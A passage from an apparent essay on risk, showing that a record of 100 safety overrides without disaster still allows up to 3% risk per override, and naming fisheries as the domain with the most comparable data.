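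Such a list would have to be long. If 100 overrides in a row caused no disaster, the chance of disaster from each one could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The project in the first section had a break-even probability of 0.2%, so showing that it was worth going ahead would take about 1,500 similar overrides without a disaster. Nobody will have 1,500 comparable launches, gas fields or AI models. Fisheries come closest, because scientists publish advice for many stocks every year, governments publish the limits they set, and later surveys show what happened to the fish.
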